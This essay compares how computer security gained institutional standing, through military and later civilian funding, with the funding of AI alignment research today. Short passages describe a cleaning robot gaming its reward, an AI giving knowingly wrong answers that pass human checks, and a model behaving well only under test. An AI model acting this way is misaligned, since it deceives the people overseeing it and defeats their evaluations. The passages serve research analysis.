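# Lessons for AI alignment from how computer security became an established discipline

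## What computer security and AI alignment are, and how a field gains standing

Computer security is the study and practice of protecting computer systems and data from people who try to read, change or disable them. It began in the late 1960s as a concern of a few people in American defence agencies. Today it is an ordinary part of computer science. Governments and companies fund it every year, universities teach it, and the people who work on it no longer have to justify it as a field. AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is about thirty-five years younger than computer security and far less established. Anyone who wants it to become an established discipline has good reason to study how security became one, and to ask whether the two fields are similar enough for that history to help.

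Suppose an online shop lets customers type in the amount they are paying, and one of them types minus $100. A carelessly written program may treat the negative payment as a refund and send the customer money. This small example of a security problem comes from *Security Mindset*, a 2022 forum post by a practitioner with more than twenty years in the field. The practitioner used to make programmers think up three such abuses for every new feature.

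*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) illustrates the alignment problem with a textbook example. A robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container, so it repeatedly dumps dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The instruction should have been about how clean the floor is. Formal proofs don't remove this difficulty. A proof about such a machine shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the machine's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is sound, the machine can still behave badly, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ isn't what anyone wanted. A further proof can't settle whether ψ is right, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

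### Attackers, and systems that go wrong by themselves

Both examples involve a gap in a rule. In the shop, a person looks for the gap and profits from it, while the vacuum cleaner reaches it just by following its instruction. The main difference between the fields is that security deals with human attackers, while in alignment the system's own behaviour may be the problem.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses an example from communications to show that the difference decides which tools work. Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line, along with a checksum, CRC(m), which is a short number computed from the message. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives, and if it differs from the one Alice sent, he knows that noise has damaged the message. The checksum doesn't protect against an eavesdropper, Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum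 to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code, MAC(m, k), that also depends on a secret key k that only she and Bob have.

Lin and his co-authors sort the problems of AI by intent. They use "AI safety" for preventing unintended harm, including harm from misaligned objectives, and "AI security" for resisting deliberate attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) instead groups misalignment with deliberate attack. It describes the driver of misuse as "The user is an adversary" and the driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary". Its example of misalignment is an AI that gives confident answers that pass human checking even though it knows they are wrong (the paper uses "know" very broadly). It treats only honest mistakes as unintended, such as when an AI overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line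 needs maintenance.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because it depends on what sort of system one has in mind. An hour's watching is enough to expose the vacuum cleaner's behaviour. The training procedure is not an opponent either, since it has no plan to defeat the model's designers. But if training produces a model that can tell a test from real use, and that behaves well only in the test, the designers do have an opponent, and ordinary testing fails them for much the same reason that a checksum fails Alice. Security people have met something close to this. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious programs that check whether they are running on a virtual machine, the software imitation of a computer on which analysts examine suspect code, and do nothing harmful there. Shah and his co-authors accordingly take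 their second line of defence from security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. One difference is that whoever wrote the malicious program wanted the damage, while a misaligned model may do damage that nobody wanted.

Attackers have also helped the security field, because every break-in gives some customer a reason to pay for protection. A security researcher interviewed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, said that someone usually notices a vulnerability that already exists, and the only uncertainty is how long a malicious party will take to use it. It is harder to ask funders to support work on the most severe harms from AI, because researchers must prepare the remedy before they have clear evidence of the capability that makes it necessary. Shah and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma".

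### Two short histories

Before the 1960s a computer sat in a locked room that few people could enter. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, traces the whole subject of security to the arrival of time-sharing, the running of one computer for many users at once, which first made users a threat to each other's data. The main dates after that are these:

- 1967: speakers at a national computing conference in the United States discuss the security of time-shared machines.
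- 1972: a panel under James Anderson reports to the US Air Force, two years after the Ware report had laid out the problem.
- 1980: the first IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy meets in Oakland, California.
- 1983: the US Defense Department issues the Orange Book, its criteria for grading the security of computer systems.
- 1988: a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads across the Internet, and the first emergency response team follows.
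- 1990s: professional certificates and university research centres appear.

Alignment has a shorter list.

- 2000s: the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky publish on the dangers of machines more capable than people.
- 2016: researchers led by Dario Amodei publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".
- 2023: the British government founds the AI Safety Institute, since February 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), and other governments set up institutes of their own.
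- 2026: the field has a grant programme under AISI's lead, the Alignment Project, and a journal, the Alignment Journal.

The 2016 paper turned a philosophical concern into problems that machine-learning researchers could work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the 2016 paper's five problems: negative side effects (damage done in the course of a task), reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the score stands for, as the vacuum cleaner does), scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot check piece by piece), safe exploration (trying things out without causing harm), and robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

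Ten years on, the aim itself is still in dispute. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee alignment across all the conditions in which people will use a system, and that even near-perfect alignment may not be enough because of repeated exposure. For example, a model that fails once in a million tasks will fail about ten times in ten million. One can fairly ask whether this makes alignment research futile or merely unfinished, and researchers have faced a similar question in computer security for decades.

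### Money, venues, credentials and respect

Institutional standing means a field's dependable access to money, publication venues, jobs and credentials, and the respect of the wider discipline. Dependability matters most. A field funded by a single generous patron has very little standing, because the patron could withdraw the money.

A field needs more than good ideas to gain standing. In 2005, the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a general theory of scientific and intellectual movements, which they defined as collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. As Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, summarises it, such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to funding and jobs, has places where members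 spend time with possible recruits, and presents its ideas in terms that fit the concerns of the people it must persuade. Frickel told Muehlhauser that the belief that the best new ideas drive science is comforting but largely mistaken, and that ideas win when their champions organise support for them.

Money is the easiest of the four measures to observe. A programme that keeps its funding after the official who started it leaves is a much better sign of standing than a large first grant, and several independent funders are better than one. In *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Schell, a retired US Air Force colonel who helped to create the Orange Book, says the work needs both willing funders and researchers who want to do it, and that researchers rarely persist where funders seem indifferent.

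A field meets the test for venues if it has a recurring conference or journal that rejects some papers and where publishing helps researchers get jobs outside the field's own organisations. A workshop attached to another field's conference is an early, weak sign. The number of papers on a problem does not indicate that it has been solved. Williams-King's paper cites an estimate of some 9,000 papers on how to stop tiny alterations to a picture from fooling an image classifier, a narrow question, and none of them provides a satisfactory lasting defence.

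Credentials count toward a field's standing when someone outside the field requires them, such as an employer who hires only people with a certificate or a university that requires a course for a degree. Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, shows how quickly such requirements can spread. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, quotes surveys of American medical schools. In 1972, none of the 94 schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did.

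Respect is the hardest to measure, and it can't be reliably inferred from the other three, since a field can have money and still be ridiculed. Better evidence is that outsiders make sacrifices or concessions for the field, as when other departments give it permanent posts or a government changes a decision on its advice. More than 8,000 people signed the open letter for which Russell and colleagues wrote their list of priorities, but signing a letter takes less commitment, so the signatures are evidence of goodwill towards the subject and only weak evidence of its standing.

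### What earlier comparisons were after

People have compared security with alignment before, mostly to borrow techniques or habits of mind. *Security Mindset* is about habits. Its writer tested the same organisation's website every year and always found the same flaw, which let an attacker insert code into its pages. Each time, the staff had written a more elaborate filter to block the previous year's attack, but a new attack got past it because nobody had fixed the way the pages handled text. The post concludes that lists of known bad inputs cover only past attacks, but also that the industry needed many bad examples before it understood the proper fix, and alignment may not get so many. The writer also found that the best predictor of how many defects an organisation had was how far its leaders supported security, through pay and dismissal as well as speeches. That is close to a point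 about institutions, but it covers only those inside a single firm.

Williams-King and colleagues draw technical lessons from six parallels between computer security and safety fine-tuning, the extra training that developers give a finished model so that it refuses harmful requests. One parallel is that protection added late leaves gaps. The Internet's routing system, for example, has no built-in way to check whether the routes that networks announce are correct. Another is that systems whose failure would be catastrophic need formal methods, which provide mathematical guarantees, and are very expensive to make safe. Ordinary professional software has about 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines. NASA reduced this to 0.01 in one critical program of 400,000 lines, at a cost of roughly $30 million a year.

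Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, draw on immunology as well as security, and warn that analogies between such different fields have limits. Their main advice is to check a model by a different method from the one used to train it. They compare using the same method for both to a cleaner who turns on the ceiling light and catches the insects still in view, followed by an inspector who turns on the same light and sees a clean floor because the remaining insects are under the sofa. At the end, they call for shared conferences, common terms, and a public database of known failures like ATT&CK, security's catalogue of attack methods. They present these as good models to copy, but don't discuss how security developed them or who funded them.

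Very few writers have asked what AI alignment can learn from how computer security became an established discipline. Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, asked Schell in their interview whether anyone in security had begun research a decade or two before it was needed. Schell said yes, citing the reports of 1970 and 1972, but did not expect there to be many other cases and thought that even the known ones had seldom delivered results in time. Schell also blamed vested interests, including an industry that profits from insecure products. In an essay Microsoft published in 2025, Baker also discusses institutions, judging security's standards and testing to be "at best a partial success" and expecting AI's to succeed and fail in similar ways.

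### What a single success can prove

The steps that computer security took before it gained standing did not necessarily produce that standing. Other fields may have taken the same steps and disappeared, and the histories of such fields are rarely written. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how badly this can mislead in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. She took three admired studies that covered only cases where the outcome of interest had occurred, and tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to the outcome. The conclusions changed all three times. A comparison with security alone is even more vulnerable to this problem because it rests on a single successful case.

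Muehlhauser's 2017 study, written for a philanthropic funder, found that the usual ways of building up a young field (workshops, fellowships, professorships and so on) often worked. But he chose the fields partly for their similarity to research on AI risk and for the quality of the sources, so they are not a random sample. The study is more useful for the failures it describes. Cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology both went to the public before they had much technical work to show, and both disparaged scientists in neighboring fields. Muehlhauser thinks it plausible that the resulting hostility stunted both fields.

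Fields also grow for reasons unrelated to their members' efforts. The Cold War helped computer security grow, and Schell reports that the American government lost much of its urgency about the hardest security problems when the war ended. Not everything a successful field does moves it forward. Government and manufacturers invested heavily in the Orange Book but eventually largely abandoned it, as Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

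If even one field gained standing without something, that thing is not indispensable. Computer security gained standing without being able to guarantee results, so alignment need not guarantee them to become a proper discipline, although its researchers often hear that it must. The historian Rebecca Slayton is writing a book on this subject. *Rebecca Slayton*, a profile from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, summarises her argument that security experts cannot prove systems are secure, and that they gained credibility by exposing threats and weaknesses while admitting that more remained hidden.

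## The Ware and Anderson reports and the first military research programme

The US Air Force's Military Airlift Command carried cargo and passengers for all the armed services. Nearly all of its work was unclassified, but it occasionally had to keep a mission secret while using its usual aircraft and crews. By 1970 the command was waiting for new mainframe computers and wanted to run all its work on them, including secret missions, while people without security clearance continued to use the same machines. Lipner, who then worked for MITRE, a government-funded research centre that advised the Air Force, calls this the most demanding of several such requests. Another came from the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon, which wanted programmers with Secret clearance to write models that analysts would run on Top Secret data.

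Before time-sharing, computers ran one job after another, and users handed in punched cards and came back later for the printout. Time-sharing put the programs and data of many users in main memory at the same time, and the users sat at terminals in other rooms or buildings, where no operator could see them. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) point out in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that the universities that developed time-sharing had to stop one user's program from overwriting another's. The universities were not much concerned if a program read another user's data, but the armed services were very concerned about it.

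The Air Force could keep its secrets by buying a separate computer for each level of classification, or by clearing every user for the most secret data on the machine. Both options were expensive and lost much of the benefit of time-sharing, so the military had a reason to pay for security research well before most other computer users saw one.

### The 1967 session and the Ware task force

In the spring of 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, organised a session on computer security at a national computing conference in Atlantic City. Until then people had discussed the subject mostly inside the defence establishment. One of the speakers, Bernard Peters, openly said that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, although the agency was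 then very secretive.

Peters told the audience that designers must treat users' programs as hostile and stop them from reading or writing outside their own area of memory. He wanted the critical code to be small, so that someone in authority could be persuaded to approve it. He was much too hopeful in guessing that a properly designed system would cost perhaps ten percent more than a minimal one. Twenty years later, Ware (1987) wrote in *Computer Security Policy Issues* that specialists had come to regard a secure operating system as difficult and expensive to build.

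In the same year a large defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on an IBM computer it was using for a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department discovered that it had no policy for such a case. Ware recalled what was probably the same machine, which supported the secret development of a fighter and was to serve some 1,500 commercial terminals in unprotected places. In October 1967 the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which had paid for much of the early work on time-sharing, set up a task force chaired by Ware. Its members came from the NSA, the CIA, defence contractors and universities.

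The task force delivered *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) in February 1970. Its members concluded that existing technology could not protect secrets on a machine that uncleared people also used, and that buyers shouldn't expect ordinary commercial software to provide the necessary controls. MacKenzie and Pottinger find no sign of an immediate response.

Secrecy is part of the explanation. Officials classified the report Confidential because, Ware later said, government agencies had taken part and readers might have mistaken its contents for future policy. ARPA lifted the classification in 1975, and RAND reissued the report for a wider audience in 1979. In the meantime, most of industry and the civilian government agencies had no access to it.

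But the Air Force could read the report, and it too did little at first. Roger Schell, then an Air Force major, complained that Ware's group had listed the problems but offered "almost nothing by way of solutions". Members of a later Air Force panel thought the report might have done harm, because the conditions it set out were necessary but not sufficient for security, and a buyer could satisfy all of them and still own an insecure system. Ware disagreed, and maintained in 1987 that anyone who followed the 1970 report could still do a good job. Lipner credits the report with one large effect, which was to show the Military Airlift Command that it couldn't have what it wanted, although the command continued to want it.

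### The Anderson panel

In the summer of 1971, soon after finishing a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Schell joined the Electronic Systems Division, the part of the Air Force that developed new computer systems. His commanding officer pressed him to get "expert opinion" behind his plans, which led to a panel headed by James Anderson, a consultant, and Edward Glaser, a professor at Case Western Reserve University. The panel met six times between February and September 1972. Schell's group recruited members from the NSA partly for their expertise and partly because their presence would suggest that the intelligence agencies approved.

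Of the panel's ten members (Lipner was one), three had served on Ware's task force, and Ware had thanked two more for their help. Schell, the officer who wanted a research programme, commissioned the study and supplied its two central technical ideas, the reference monitor and the security kernel. The panel then recommended the programme. Its report was therefore not an outsider's verdict on whether the Air Force needed to spend the money, though that doesn't make the ideas wrong.

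The panel's evidence that existing systems were unsafe came from tiger teams, groups hired to break into a system to show its weaknesses. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that no known tiger team had yet failed. But the panel doubted the method's value as a test of security. If a team gets in, the owner can repair the hole it used but doesn't know how many others there are, and a failed attempt shows almost nothing, because a better team might have succeeded. Schell had seen organisations spend millions of dollars on repairs to no purpose. Anyone who tests an AI model by trying to provoke bad behaviour faces the same difficulty, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers weren't clever enough.

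The panel attributed the weakness to manufacturers having designed their systems to contain accidents. In the commercial world, it had seemed unrealistic that a customer would deliberately try to seize control of the machine. The panel saw little chance of adding protection once the systems were built.

The Anderson report estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it couldn't safely mix users on one machine. The Air Force had to pay for duplicate computers, for guarding and encrypting remote terminals, and for clearing staff who would not otherwise have needed it. Better security might cut the cost of running the computers that handled classified data by 20 to 40 percent. The panel proposed a research and development programme costing $8 million, or about one month of the estimated loss.

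These were the advocates' own figures, but using them was a shrewd way to make the case. The panel also warned about enemy spies, but its estimate didn't depend on persuading anyone that a disaster was coming, because the Air Force was already paying for the lack of security out of its ordinary budget. People seeking money for alignment research might do well to look for similar costs, such as what a company spends on having people do work it would rather give to an AI system but can't trust the system to do.

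### The reference monitor and the security kernel

The panel's technical direction began with the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to data, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough to analyse completely. The security kernel is the software that implements it. Suppose an uncleared clerk at the airlift command runs a program that asks for the file of next week's secret flights. The program can reach the file only by calling a routine in the kernel, which compares the clerk's clearance with the file's classification and refuses the request. If the kernel handles every such request correctly and no program can alter it, mistakes elsewhere in the operating system should not reveal the secret.

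Designers had been adding controls to very large existing operating systems, any part of which might contain a fatal error. With a kernel, they had to get only a small part right. The demonstration kernel that MITRE built for a minicomputer had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions in all. A small kernel also suited military use because only a few people wrote the critical code, which made it easier to guard against a hostile programmer planting a secret entrance.

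The kernel also gave research managers specific projects to fund. One group could work out a mathematical definition of security (the best known is the Bell–LaPadula model), another could build a kernel, and a third could try to prove that the kernel satisfied the definition. Ware's task force had described the danger well but left no comparable programme of work. The Anderson panel turned that danger into problems researchers could work on, roughly as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" later did for alignment.

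The panel assumed that once the research was finished, the government would issue specifications and suppliers would build what it asked for. It hardly considered that computer companies made products for a broad market, in which the government was one customer among many. Lipner, who signed the plan, finds this large gap surprising forty years later.

### Project Guardian and its sponsors

Schell's division started paying for projects before the panel reported. MITRE and Case Western Reserve worked on mathematical models, and MITRE also worked on its kernel. Schell also persuaded the Pentagon data centre to buy Multics, a time-sharing system that Honeywell sold and that MIT had helped to design with security as a basic aim.

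The main effort was Project Guardian, which aimed to rebuild Multics around a security kernel. The plan also called for Honeywell to build a small secure computer to handle communications between the mainframe and its terminals. Schell raised the money from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell, and Honeywell, MIT and MITRE did the work. Some senior people in the Air Force thought that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully supported the funding. By 1976 the arrangement had collapsed. Work on the new Multics stopped early in the design phase, and nobody completed it.

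The research continued because ARPA was already involved. Steve Walker, a computer scientist who had moved there from the NSA in 1974, managed both its security research and the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. He had helped Schell to fund Guardian, and when it ended he kept the money coming. By the late 1970s ARPA was paying for all or part of at least four secure operating systems:

- a version of IBM's mainframe software with a security kernel, at the System Development Corporation;
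- a version of the Unix operating system with a kernel, at Ford Aerospace;
- Honeywell's communications computer, rescued from Guardian and given an operating system of its own;
- a kernel-based Unix at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Meanwhile, the NSA funded the design of the Provably Secure Operating System at SRI, a research institute in California. NSA researchers also helped Walker run ARPA's projects.

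All this depended on a small number of people. Ware estimated that about twenty people had a good understanding of the security of classified systems when his task force reported. The same people appeared on one committee after another, and officials moved between the same few offices. Walker went from the NSA to ARPA and in 1978 to the office of the Secretary of Defense, where he turned policy towards grading commercial products. Schell became deputy director of the centre that did the grading. It is unclear who would have paid for the work after 1976 if Walker had not taken an interest in 1974.

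The field was still short of independent funders. The Air Force, ARPA and the NSA had separate budgets and somewhat different aims, but all three belonged to the Defense Department. Those separate budgets were still enough to save the work. ARPA had been a partner in Guardian for about two years before the project failed, so Walker already knew the researchers and thought their approach plausible. A new field would be wise to bring in a second sponsor while the first is still enthusiastic.

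### What military money bought

On a favourable reading, military sponsorship created the field in these years. Ware wrote that by the end of the 1970s researchers knew what designing a secure operating system involved and had a modest body of results to build on. Little was happening in the commercial world. Ware recalled that manufacturers didn't want to raise the subject in case customers decided that computers were risky and stopped buying them. Without military sponsorship, the field might have developed much later.

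Some of the military work later found use in consumer products. At a 2022 discussion transcribed in *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)* (Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues, 2023), Trent Jaeger of Pennsylvania State University gave the example of mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that users can't override. Researchers first developed it for military use, and Android phones now rely on it. Jaeger also said the best accounts he had seen of how to build a secure system came from the projects of the 1970s and 1980s, although his graduate students had never heard of them.

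The unfavourable reading is that the sponsors' needs defined the subject too narrowly. Nobody on Ware's task force represented commercial users. The task force also deliberately chose to copy the rules for classified paper documents into the computer, because its members thought computer people would never persuade the defence establishment to change them. This was sensible given their client, but it made security largely a matter of who may read what.

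Businesses have different security needs from the military. As Ware described it in 1987, the military expected a foreign opponent with money, skill and patience, while the typical threat to a company was an employee who saw a chance to steal and took it. A company needs to know that nobody has falsified its accounts, which can matter more to it than whether somebody has read them. It can also put a price on its losses and refuse protection that costs more, whereas a lost military secret is hard to price. Ware added that the military's own supply, payroll and medical systems had much the same needs as a business, so the research suited only part of the department that was paying for it.

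Other people were already asking broader questions. In December 1972, two months after the Anderson report, the National Bureau of Standards and the Association for Computing Machinery held a workshop in California. It had working groups on access, auditing, identification, management controls and measurement (Reed and Branstad, *Controlled Accessibility Workshop Report*). Ware credits the Privacy Act of 1974 with showing civil agencies that they could and should spend money on protecting their computers. Neither the workshop nor the Act led to anything like the military's series of research projects.

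Secrecy did further damage in the 1980s. Neumann, Bishop and colleagues recall in *Reflections on the 30th Anniversary of the IEEE Symposium* that frustration grew as worried agencies classified the technology researchers were working on.

Without the Defense Department there would probably have been no substantial research community in the 1970s, since hardly anyone else was willing to pay for the work. But the department also set the community's main question through its funding. MacKenzie and Pottinger judge that the problem Peters posed in 1967, how to build security into the software of a large shared machine, dominated research for much of the next twenty years. A sponsor with an urgent problem can establish a field quickly, but researchers may then find it hard to work on problems that matter to others.

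### Civilian money after 2000

More than thirty years after Ware's report, computer security still had little standing in American universities. On 10 October 2001 William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, told a congressional committee that only 100 to 200 people were doing serious research on it. Nextgov's *More cybersecurity study 'crucial'* (2001) also reports a quick survey by Eugene Spafford of Purdue University, who found that 24 universities had produced 23 doctorates in the subject between them in three years. Wulf complained that nobody had questioned the assumptions inherited from the mainframes of the 1960s, above all the reliance on a strong outer wall, which leaves everything inside exposed once an attacker gets through.

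Wulf blamed the way the government paid for research. No agency thought that basic research on security was its responsibility, so money came in short bursts for quick fixes and good scientists stayed away. This is a little unfair to ARPA, which had supported long-term work in the 1970s, but ARPA's job was defence and it had never taken responsibility for the field. Another witness, Terry Benzel of the company Network Associates, asked for ten times the existing budget, but nobody knew how large that budget was. Wulf was more cautious. According to Route Fifty's *More money is needed for cybersecurity, researchers say* (2001), he doubted that the field could spend $100 million if Congress provided it immediately. He wanted a commitment long enough for serious scientists to build careers on. The field needed more money, but it had 200 researchers and training more would take years, so it could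 not use a large sum quickly.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of university science, was starting its first computer security programme when Carl Landwehr arrived to run it, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the University of Michigan's *Carl Landwehr Wins the 2025 CRA Distinguished Service Award* (2025), a colleague credits him with creating the programme, but Landwehr says that two NSF officials, Kamal Abdali and Helen Gill, had organised it and written the announcement before he came. Landwehr and colleagues report that the first call drew about 140 proposals and that the NSF funded about 37 of them with just under $5 million, or about $135,000 each.

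Congress then passed the Cyber Security Research and Development Act of 2002. According to the National Academies' *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007), Congress found that there was too little long-term funding, poor coordination between government, universities and industry, and too few outstanding researchers. These findings were similar to the complaints made in 2001.

The new law did not settle the matter. A presidential advisory committee, PITAC, asked the agencies what they were spending and published their answers in *Cyber Security* (PITAC, 2005).

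| Agency | Security research, about 2004 | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA (the later name of ARPA) | $40–150 million | Little or no fundamental research; more of it classified than before |
| NSF | $76 million | Unclassified, mostly at universities |
| NSA | About $50 million | Mostly short-term; about $3 million to universities |
| Department of Homeland Security | $18 million | Mostly short-term |
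| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $9.7 million | Measurement and standards |

The wide range for DARPA shows how poorly the government knew its own spending. In 2010 Congress's auditors were still asking for a way to track it (GAO, *Key Cybersecurity Challenges Need to Be Addressed to Improve Research and Development*).

PITAC estimated that American universities employed fewer than 250 computer security specialists. The NSF's main security programme received 390 proposals in 2004 and funded 32, or 8 percent, about a third of the rate across the NSF. Reviewers thought at least a quarter of the proposals deserved support. The committee asked for another $90 million a year for the NSF. Spafford was a member of the subcommittee that did the work, and its members quoted Wulf's testimony with approval, so the report does not independently confirm what the two men had told Congress,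 although its budget figures came from the agencies.

PITAC objected to classified research because most university researchers had no clearance and couldn't take part, companies couldn't use the results, and classified projects trained fewer new specialists than open research would have with the same money. The committee also considered the stability of funding separately from the amount, because people will enter a field only if they expect they can stay in it.

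The NSF programme grew under a series of new names. Its budget rose from $5 million to $25 million or more within a few years, and it expanded to include the social sciences as well as computing. In 2022 Landwehr found more than 1,000 active grants, worth nearly $400 million in total.

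## The Alignment Project and who pays for alignment research

Alignment's closest equivalent to the early military research programme in computer security is the Alignment Project, a fund through which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays outside researchers to work on problems it has chosen. AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services computing credits, and investment by private funders in firms that might sell alignment products. By February 2026, new members had raised the total to £27 million.

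The Alignment Project has sixteen backers of very different kinds, whereas the Air Force, ARPA and the NSA all belonged to the Department of Defense.

| Kind of backer | From July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (all British); Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australian AI Safety Institute |
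| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Charities, research institutes and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

The government's grant listing, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, prioritized two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security" even when they try to, and how to build systems that don't try. In the first question, the AI is an untrusted insider, much as it is for Shah and colleagues, and the problem would have been familiar to a security engineer of the 1970s.

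The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute shortlisted 101 proposals, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full versions to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects in eight countries received funding, about 7.5 percent of all applications and 59 percent of those shortlisted. The £27 million total works out to an average of £450,000 per project, though individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the total includes Amazon's credits, the average in cash was lower.

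The NSF's computer security programme had a similar success rate in 2004. A low rate is good evidence that people will apply for alignment money, but weaker evidence that they have good ideas. NSF reviewers thought many of the rejected proposals deserved support. The only comparable evidence for alignment is the shortlist, which included some 41 proposals that AISI considered good enough to help develop but that went unfunded.

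Some of the successful applicants came from well outside alignment research. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are economists who study how rules and information shape people's behaviour. They are applying the same tools to AI systems and asking, among other things, what a designer can gain by making a system forget, which employers can't do with human employees. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers may be able to predict and steer the outcome.

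Frickel and Gross would expect a movement to benefit from recruits of this rank. But a two- or three-year grant is a small commitment for a professor with a named chair, and it will take longer to see whether such people stay.

A third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's seven-member advisory board. Alignment research, like computer security in 1972, is a small enough field that the same people advise the funders and do the research.

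### The second round

When the government announced the first awards in February 2026, it promised that a second round would open that summer (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The round did not open as planned, and by August AISI had closed applications and written on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to offer other academic grants.

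AISI gave no reason there, but several of the people behind the fund had left in June. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, left to lead a new non-profit called Resolution, whose other founders included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the AISI team that had run the Alignment Project. Their departure may have nothing to do with the missing round. Military security research outlasted the people who started it because Walker kept it going after 1976, but it is not yet clear whether the Alignment Project can do the same. Britain was still interested in the subject, since it announced an increase in funding for AISI in October 2026.

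### One very large grant

In July 2026 Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Resolution is to pass part of the base on to other researchers.

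OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project was $7.5 million, which the British government counted as £5.6 million. At that rate, the whole £27 million is about $36 million. One new organisation's base grant alone was therefore three times what sixty projects had shared. That grant also came much faster. It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation with Coefficient Giving, while the Alignment Project took nearly seven months from launch to its first awards.

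Irving and the other founders plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Before anyone trains a system far more capable than people, they want to find principled reasons to expect that it will behave as well in the world as it does in tests. They propose to combine theory with experiments and to have AI systems do much of the work.

This was the foundation's largest AI safety grant, but it was part of a general expansion. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and $68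 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These totals cover much more than alignment research, but they make Coefficient Giving by far the largest outside funder whose spending is known.

A field in this position has plenty of money, but its funding is not secure. Resolution started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. Other groups have spread this risk better. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, names several backers for one independent laboratory, with Coefficient Giving among the main ones. Resolution and Coefficient Giving both expect more donors soon. Resolution mentions the OpenAI Foundation and money that may follow when Anthropic goes public. But these donors' wealth would depend on the success of the companies whose systems the researchers are supposed to examine.

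Alignment also has some of the problem that Wulf saw in computer security in 2001, which was that computer security had too few researchers to use a large sum quickly. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. Resolution admits that experienced founders are scarce and that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting them. It also says it doesn't plan to hire beginners who need much supervision. Some of the new money will probably go toward higher pay for people already in the field.

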